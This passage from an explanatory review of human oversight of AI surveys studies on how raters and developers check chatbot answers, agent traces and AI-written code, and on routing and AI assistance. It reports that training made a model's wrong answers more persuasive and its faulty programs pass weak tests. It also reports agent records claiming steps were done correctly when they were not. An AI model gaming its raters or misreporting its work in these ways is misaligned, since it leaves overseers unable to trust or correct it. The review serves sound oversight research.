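An interface can help most when raters are short of time. It can take them to the relevant paragraph, mark where two answers differ, or allow them more minutes. In the reading task, a longer limit would probably have helped, because the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so they can't say how much it would have helped. A study could measure this by giving some raters three minutes and others twenty. If the catch rate is no better after twenty minutes, an interface that saves time is unlikely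 to improve it either.

An interface can supply a missing fact, such as the text of the law on rental deposits, but it can't easily supply the training needed to see that a financial model rests on a bad assumption. Catching that kind of error usually requires a different rater, which is why the judges in *GDPval* came from the relevant occupations. None of these experiments isolates the effect of knowledge, but a study could do so by giving experts and non-experts the same outputs and as much time as they want. The students who read the models' reasoning had a harder version of this problem, because the information they needed often wasn't in the text and a better layout wouldn't have supplied it.

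Persuasive faults are the hardest for an interface to deal with. Wen and colleagues gave raters the same time limit before and after the model was trained, so the limit alone can't explain why raters accepted more wrong answers after training, although it may have made them more dependent on the model's arguments. Presenting those arguments more clearly could even lead raters to accept more wrong answers. Evidence that doesn't come from the model would help. Chandna and colleagues point out that judges in an earlier study had a tool that checked whether quotations appeared in the passage. Such a tool would expose invented quotations without any extra reading, but not real ones chosen to mislead. For programs, the interface could run a large set of prepared tests. Wen and colleagues' dataset had an average of 34 tests per problem, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three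 to five tests that a rater wrote.

Such improvements may not last if developers train the model on verdicts from the new screen. Training would reward any faults that the screen still fails to expose, just as it rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. A catch rate measured before training could therefore overstate the share of errors that raters catch afterwards. Developers would have to measure it again, using seeded errors that resemble the new model's mistakes.

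## How well can people check the work of AI agents?

An AI agent gives people more to check than a chatbot does, because each step before its final answer can also go wrong. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to work out what her landlord owes her and draft a letter, then comes back an hour later. The agent has searched the web, opened a dozen pages, taken the legal deadline from one of them and done some arithmetic. She can judge only the letter, or read the record of the agent's actions, which researchers call a trace. Much of this record is the agent's own account of its work. If the agent misread the deadline, the record will probably still list "found the legal deadline" as a completed step.

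Such records can be very long. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, had an agent carry out 28 research projects. A run lasted 84 minutes on average and left behind about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. They also interviewed 12 researchers and engineers about their own use of agents, and most said making sense of a run took an hour or more. One person's runs took 5 to 30 minutes, but understanding them took 30 minutes to an hour.

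Even trained people disagree about where an agent went wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the faulty steps in long records of failed runs. They had practised on other records and had to give a specific reason for each mark, but their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.538).

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The study examined agents, so it doesn't show how often a person would have noticed the contradiction. In the other 28% of failed runs, even a careful reader of the record would have found no such evidence before the failure.

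### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for their agents in advance, planned the work with them and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Anyone who switches off approval prompts, as many Claude Code users do, has even more to check afterwards.

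The developers found finished code hard to review because they hadn't written it. They also felt they had to review all of it again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. To save effort, they used four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
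- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well enough to judge.

Not everyone took these shortcuts all the time. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while others checked prototypes only lightly.

Scientists who use AI to write code also rely heavily on whether it runs when they check it. In the survey *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% described running the code to see whether it worked, 22.5% described inspecting its output, and 19.4% described reading the code. Checking only that a program runs will reveal a crash but can miss incorrect output.

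Checking seems to be a growing part of developers' work. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice and found a shift towards verification, although some developers said they had become less cautious. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers linked the growing volume of AI-written code to tired reviewers and shallow or missed reviews. These findings rely on developers' own accounts, and measuring how many errors get through requires experiments with known faults.

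### Redesigning the record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, run at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The experiments used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its record lists the planned steps, describes every action, summarises each group of actions and includes regular screenshots.

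In the first experiment, people ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

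Participants found the record wordy and repetitive. Some saw something doubtful but trusted the agent anyway. Others didn't notice choices the agent had made for them. For example, the aquarium had a different price for Washington residents, and only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet followed by the assumptions the agent had made. People judged finished answers and could still open the full record.

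| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Linked explanation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page. Developers who trust an agent because its plan looks good run the same risk.

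People did best with the checklist but took over two minutes longer. Some of these differences may come from the tasks, because each display had a different set. The times also include thinking aloud and typing an explanation.

### The same catch rate, with more confidence

In the third experiment, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshots.

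Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, four with the original record and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could continue. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| Measure | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
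| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time, error caught | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average time, error missed | 252 s | 234 s |
| Confidence, error caught | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence, error missed | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence, right answer accepted | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. When people caught an error, they took 41 seconds less with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives a ratio of 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The reported value is −0.65 because the time fell. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero. Across all answers, the new display saved only 12 seconds, or 5%.

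Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% (g = 0.18), which is two more correct verdicts out of 48. Both came from fewer false alarms. The catch rate was 54% with either display, but each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement or decline.

The clearest change was in people's confidence when they missed an error, which averaged 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the original record (g = 0.85). The confidence interval for this effect, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

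With the original record, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of the errors. With the new display, they were equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted.

The ticks may explain part of this change. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's record, so they gave green ticks even to requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. In a finished product, another AI would have to place the ticks and could add mistakes of its own. People also tended to check things that were clearly right or wrong, such as arithmetic, and overlook errors elsewhere.

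The experiment may understate how much a display can affect accuracy, because participants could use the web freely and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. In ordinary use, people might depend more on the display, whether it helped or misled them.

### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how far people rely on tests, which might seem a safer basis for trust than a plan because they show what the code does. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. An agent wrote the code, which participants could read, edit, run or ask the agent about. They could hand it in only after it passed a set of automatic checks, and the instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions.

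Each person received six tasks. Two had correct code, and two had a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the fault. The other two had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. In one of these, code meant to total a gym member's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund was a simple way to expose the fault, because the total should have been zero.

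People readily identified the faults when the checks failed. But they fixed silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The researchers traced how far people got in each task:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 of 71 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
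| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between doing some checking and testing a relevant risk. Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A company that logged only whether people did extra checks would record 92%, although participants fixed fewer than half of the defects.

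Participants rarely knew they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 misses with a confidence rating. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with each person's own usual rating. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Someone could therefore treat a lower rating than usual as a reason to check again, but comparing ratings across a team wouldn't identify its most careful member.

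Sensors were less useful. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Across all participants, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect (147) than when they missed one (167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed one showed the opposite pattern, so an alarm based on this measure could warn the wrong people.

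### How far the 39% applies

The success rate depended heavily on the defect. People fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 fixed a scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A different set of six tasks could have produced a much higher or lower average.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The skill gap is a problem for anyone who trusts an agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they are least able to find its mistakes.

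People also improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but recognised defects more often in the second. The researchers had shown them their first-round results before the second round, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that one success is enough to make people relax.

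The experiment may also have made participants unusually alert, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so they might catch a smaller share in the work of an agent that is usually right. But a professional responsible for a real product may take more care than a volunteer. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people fixed faulty code but not how often they wrongly changed correct code, so their results lack the false alarm rate needed to calculate d′.

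### Does taking longer find the fault?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The clock ran until they handed in the code, so the longer time includes correcting the defect and testing the correction, which participants who missed it didn't have to do. The difference therefore may not mean that people who take longer find more faults.

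According to the typing records, people spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. Multiplying these shares by the average times gives roughly 6.7 and 2.5 minutes, so about four of the five extra minutes passed without typing. People may have spent this time reading and thinking, which might have led them to the defect, or waiting for the agent to rewrite the code after they had found it.

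Differences between the tasks suggest that spending more time isn't enough to catch a defect. The scheduling task took 8.7 minutes on average and almost nobody fixed its defect, while most people fixed the one in the refund task, which took 6.1 minutes. A person can spend a long time on code without thinking of the test that would expose the defect.

In the browsing study, people only gave a verdict, so their times include no repair work. With the original record, they took 271 seconds when they caught an error and 252 when they missed one. With the new display, they took 230 and 234 seconds. These small differences suggest that much of the five-minute gap in the coding study came after people had noticed the defect, although the timer may have made the browsing times more alike.

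Dissanayake and colleagues still found a strong link between time and success after adjusting for the round, the order of the tasks and repeated measurements of the same people. These adjustments can't show whether the extra time came before the success or after it. Researchers could record when each person first identifies the defect and exclude the time after that. A better test would be to randomly require some people to review the code for at least ten minutes. Until someone does this, companies can't assume that a minimum review time will help catch more faults, because reviewers might just rerun the same example for longer.

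### Faster, easier and more accurate checking

A display can also make checking feel easier without saving time. Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a tool that shows an agent's run as a branching tree, including options the agent postponed or rejected. Users can arrange the results in six ways, such as a table or a timeline. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics they chose, one with Atlas and one with a standard chat window and document viewer, and had 20 minutes per run.

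The median NASA-TLX workload score was 12.0 with the standard tools and 8.8 with Atlas, on a scale from 0 to 20 (60 and 44 on the usual 100-point scale). Workload was lower with Atlas for 13 of the 14 people. Both sessions had the same time limit, so a shorter task can't explain the difference.

Participants also said that Atlas helped them understand the agent's decisions much better, even though the standard chat contained the same information about rejected options. But they had 20 minutes for 170 items, or about seven seconds each, so they couldn't have checked everything with either tool. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether Atlas helped people judge the runs more accurately, and they say their results don't show that it did.

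In a later week-long trial, the agent's chat summary gave one participant the impression that an experiment had worked, but the tool's tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data. A study with seeded errors could measure how often people catch problems like this with each tool.

In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about agents' records using a new display and a standard one. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. One score of 50% lowered the standard display's average accuracy. If that was one participant's score, the other seven averaged about 84%, so the improvement in accuracy was probably smaller than it looks.

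However, these were questions about facts in the record, such as how the agent spent its time or what files it produced, and participants received guidance on where to look. An overseer usually has to notice that something is wrong without knowing what to look for.

| Study | Faster | Easier | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final display | 5% overall, 15% when people caught an error | Easier to navigate, but still overwhelming for some | Same catch rate |
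| Suh and colleagues | Same time limit | Lower workload for 13 of 14 people | Not tested |
| Zhao, Sohn and colleagues | 38% | Lower mental demand, effort and frustration | Yes, for looking up facts |

Better navigation helps people quickly find the evidence for what an agent claims to have done. It helps less when the agent left something out, such as a website it never opened or a test it never ran. A list of assumptions can reveal some omissions, but only those its author thought to include.

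Faster checking is useful even if the catch rate stays the same, because people can use the time they save to check more work. The gain could disappear if the display also makes them so confident that they stop checking sooner. Testing whether a display improves the catch rate would take a much larger experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, researchers would need about 375 verdicts on faulty outputs for each display, compared with the 24 in the browsing study.

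## Does AI assistance save the rater effort, and does it keep judgments accurate?

AI can save people a great deal of effort by deciding which outputs they need to judge. It has been less successful at helping them with each judgment. In a large Google DeepMind study, every form of help made judgments slower, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict often repeated its mistakes.

Suppose a developer wants to check the chatbot's claim that the tenant's landlord has 60 days to return the deposit. With assistance, an AI gives the rater help such as a page of rental law, a list of possible faults or its own verdict. With routing, an AI judges the claim first, and a person sees it only if the AI is unsure. A developer can also combine the two. The hope is that people and AI together will be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. This can only happen if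 they make different mistakes.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

The DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels to score 475 crowdworkers and an AI they had trained to check facts. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported the claims, and gave a verdict.

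The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the crowdworkers' majority verdict.

| Who judges | Accuracy | Estimated rater-hours |
|---|---|---|
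| One crowdworker per sentence | 75.1% | 76 |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% | 419 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 0 |
| AI, with crowdworkers on uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 61 |
| The same, with crowdworkers shown evidence | 91.3% | about 104 |

The crowdworkers gave 25.2 ratings an hour without help, and the analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Judging all 1,918 sentences would therefore take them about 419 hours (1,918 × 5.5 / 25.2), while judging only the 280 uncertain ones would take about 61. Routing only the uncertain sentences to crowdworkers saves 358 hours, or 85% of the human work. It's also more accurate, because the AI judged the other sentences better than the crowdworkers did.

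How much routing adds to the AI's accuracy depends on how many items go to people and how much better people are at judging them:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

Here, people judged 14.6% of the sentences. On those sentences, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time, so the accuracy gain across all sentences is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 percentage points.

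The 61 hours are probably an underestimate, since they are based on the average speed across all the sentences, and the uncertain ones are likely to take longer. The total also excludes the time people spent writing examples to train the AI and supplying the correct labels. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate it, although a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

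A more serious problem is that routing can't correct the AI's confident mistakes. The AI misjudged roughly 236 sentences, and about 125 of them were among the 1,638 that no person would see. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of about 72 crowdworkers, and gave a tenth group no help. Each kind of help showed different parts of the AI's work, from search results alone to the full set of quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.

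| What crowdworkers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. A crowdworker who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict was much more likely to be right when the AI was right, but was right less than half the time when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, which the researchers measured as how much less accurate assisted raters were than unassisted raters on sentences the AI got wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to this display didn't prevent the drop in accuracy. People also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and confidence, but when they saw the verdict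 alone, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

Showing search results with quotations was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results alone made little difference, perhaps because raters still had to find the relevant passage. A debate format, with one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, didn't help either. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored it.

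The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Showing only quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same on other sentences, showing the reasoning and verdict would give higher accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But routing sends people the cases where the AI does badly, so a developer who tested the two displays on ordinary sentences could easily pick the wrong display for uncertain ones.

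In Jain and colleagues' study, all nine kinds of help made judgments take longer. Raters took longest with search results alone, and quotations also added a lot of time. The average times appear only in a chart, without exact figures.

In a further round of the study, crowdworkers who were given search results and quotations made 14.8 ratings an hour, or about four minutes each, compared with 2.4 minutes for unassisted ratings in the first round. The two speeds aren't directly comparable, because the first round covered every sentence and the later one covered only the 611 with confidence of 75% or less. At 14.8 ratings an hour, judging the 280 uncertain sentences takes about 104 hours. That is a quarter of the time needed to have people judge everything, but the saving comes from sending people only the uncertain sentences, not from the assistance.

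### Practice and help

The 91.3% figure comes from that further round, which was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% for unassisted routing comes from the first round. So the two-point difference combines the effect of the quotations with the effect of practice.

A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Practised crowdworkers without assistance judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unassisted group. This 6.8-point gain is slightly larger than the gain beginners got from the quotations. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% for practised crowdworkers without help and 90.5% for those with quotations, a negligible difference.

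Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A person who can already find and weigh the evidence has less to gain from the AI's conclusion, and accepting it can still lead them to a wrong judgment. A developer who keeps the same raters for months would therefore have to retest whether the assistance helps as they improve.

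Training might also take less effort than assistance if its benefits last, since raters need time to read the quotations for every sentence. Jain and colleagues didn't compare the effort involved. They also didn't train people deliberately; the improvement came from repeated work on this and similar tasks.

### Help with finding bugs

In the OpenAI study *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors working without AI help took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique of code that ChatGPT had produced. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. Answers in the related training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, which take a minute or two to read, so the contractors probably spent most of the 50 minutes checking and writing.

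The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write such critiques. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them. They then compared critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these preferences to train a reward model for CriticGPT. The researchers kept some of the inserted bugs out of training and used them as seeded errors to test people and models.

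CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. But it invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. The researchers could adjust the length of the critiques, but didn't know which balance of real and false bugs would produce the best training data.

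Some contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as the model's and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't report how long the editing took, so we don't know how much of the 50 minutes it saved.

Another experiment suggests that a critic can save effort by showing people where to look. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people reviewed flawless-rated answers again without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. At those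 rates, finding one bad answer takes about four reviews with the critic and 17 without it. Some reviewers may have accepted persuasive but mistaken critiques, which would make the critic look more useful than it was.

CriticGPT's critiques made no significant difference when contractors judged much harder code, because the model often couldn't find the bugs itself. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming contest problem was correct, without running either. CriticGPT dates from 2024, and a stronger critic might do better on the same problems. It would also need to help with the harder problems that a stronger model gets wrong.

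### Later tests on other tasks

Two studies from 2026 tried routing and assistance on a wider range of tasks and found much less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,886 questions on subjects such as science, long stories and deceptive behaviour by AI. On the questions used to test routing, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than GPT-5-mini alone and could easily be due to chance.

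The AI still gave between 93% and 99% of the answers, so this kind of routing takes very little human time. But the result is hardly better than using the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. In the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

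*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks chosen because both people and AI make mistakes on them. The 3,957 items included unsafe plans by AI agents, lies told by chatbots and questions about local customs. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the crowdworkers' majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so accuracy would be 78.0% if someone always knew which of the two to believe.

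Nobody has found a reliable way to tell when to use the AI's answer and when to use a person's. In one study, researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than with the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. DeepMind's fact-checking AI was unsure about the sentences where human help was useful, but other AIs evidently can't be relied on to do the same.

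Both studies also tested showing people possible answers. Xu and colleagues gave crowdworkers the AI's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Shi and colleagues gave people up to three, in random order and without the AI's confidence, to discourage them from simply accepting its top answer. In another condition, the AI broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers in which it had high confidence. The table shows how each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

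| Study | Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Search results and quotations | +8 | +2.5, not significant |
| Jain and colleagues | The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | about +15 | about −16 |
| Xu and colleagues | Two likeliest answers | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three possible answers | +7.3 | −16.1 |
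| Shi and colleagues | Smaller questions, mostly answered | +11.5 | −14.4 |

In Shi and colleagues' study, neither kind of help changed overall accuracy by more than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people had become much worse at correcting the AI. On detailed unsafe plans by agents, for instance, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% when people were given possible answers and to 84.9% when they were given smaller questions.

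Offering alternatives didn't prevent over-reliance. In the lie-detection task, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The smaller questions were meant to divide the work between person and AI, but in the task about local customs the AI had already answered 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers. People who worked this way also reported more confidence, as with the redesigned record of the browsing agent. This can cause a routing rule to select the wrong answer if it relies on whichever side is more confident.

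These comparisons are weaker evidence than DeepMind's. Shi and colleagues collected each condition separately and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the AI they were compared with could on two of the tasks. This may explain why seeing possible answers reduced people's accuracy on factual questions by 26.3 points. The only finding the researchers report about time is that much slower judgments were not consistently more accurate.

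Breaking up a task can also hide the fault raters are supposed to find. In Xu and colleagues' study, a rater had to decide whether the chatbot in a conversation about gardening was behaving suspiciously. The AI divided the conversation into questions about gardening, and none were about the chatbot's behavior. Breaking up tasks helped with some questions about long texts and facts, but didn't raise accuracy on any of the three sets of deception tasks.

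### Why people accept wrong advice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. They say people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. Researchers have often explained over-reliance instead as a mental bias or misplaced trust.

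The idea can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, checking catches an error with probability d, and a right answer is worth V to the person. If c is the cost of checking, it pays to check when

q × d × V > c

Suppose a crowdworker earns $15 an hour and gets an extra 10 cents for each correct verdict. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking catches 80% of its errors, checking an answer earns an average of 1.6 cents, which is less than four seconds' pay. Looking up the law on rental deposits takes minutes, so the crowdworker loses money by checking. A tenant who could lose her deposit has a much better reason to look it up.

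Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice about equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more. Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

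These results could explain why so many earlier studies found that explanations don't help. If reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives people no new reason to check the AI's answer. But in a maze, anyone can check a suggested path by following it to see whether it hits a wall. Many explanations of factual claims or code can't be checked so directly, and a reader may find a wrong one convincing.

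DeepMind's study supports only part of this account. Jain and colleagues offered some crowdworkers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. The bonus led people to put in more effort. They worked more slowly, and their accuracy without AI help on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them just as much with the bonus as without it.

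One possible reason is that the bonus was all or nothing, so it gave little incentive to anyone who thought 80% was out of reach. Another is that the crowdworkers did check but found the AI's reasoning persuasive. In the inequality, d would then be low, because checking against a misleading explanation rarely exposes the error, so paying people to check for longer can't help much.

### Lowering the cost of checking

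The inequality suggests that useful help should reduce c, by making an error quicker to check for, or increase d, by making it easier to recognise. If the assistant shows the passage of the law that gives landlords 30 days, the rater can compare it with the chatbot's 60 in a few seconds. If it instead reports, with 90% confidence, that the sentence is inaccurate, finding the law takes as long as before. The verdict only makes it easier to answer without checking the law, and the rater may conclude from the high confidence that q is too small to worry about.

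Help also takes time to read, so it saves time only if reading it and then checking is faster than checking alone. DeepMind's quotations made judgments slower. They may still have made a proper check faster, if people who would otherwise have guessed now followed the links and read the sources. Time per judgment depends on both how long each check takes and how often people check, so it can't separate the two effects. To do that, researchers could ask every rater to record the passage that settles the question, and compare how long this takes with and without help.

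An interface can instead make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking, for example by making people wait before they see its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct advice. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This approach might suit a few high-stakes approvals, but it adds effort to every judgment.

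A list of possible faults can save a rater much more time than a verdict can, if each fault is quick to check. Suppose a critic suggests four bugs in a program and each takes three minutes to confirm or dismiss. The rater finishes in 12 minutes instead of the 50 that OpenAI's contractors needed. But a rater who checks only those four suggestions will miss any other bugs. Looking for them means reading and testing the rest of the program, which could take most of the 38 minutes saved.

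Routing saves time in a similar way, because nobody checks the cases on which the AI is confident. In DeepMind's data, those cases contained more than half of the AI's errors. A developer could estimate how many errors get through by asking trained fact-checkers to judge a random sample of those cases. In a sample of 5%, or 82 sentences, they could expect to find about six errors. The crowdworkers wouldn't be suitable, since they were less accurate than the AI on these cases.

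## Which figures should be reported beside a reward-model gain?

Someone planning a project can make little use of a gain in a reward model's score without also knowing how many hours of human work it took and how often the raters were wrong. A short list of figures would cover both, and annotation software already records some of them.

### An experiment without the times

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reward models from the company Skywork AI. The same annotators chose between pairs of answers in three ways. In the simplest, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain and how to judge that particular pair. In the fullest, they followed a detailed protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.

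The researchers then used each set of labels to improve a reward model that had an average score of 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain | Time per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 | Not reported |
| AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 | Not reported |
| Full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 | Not reported |

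Liu and colleagues give times only for the whole project. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

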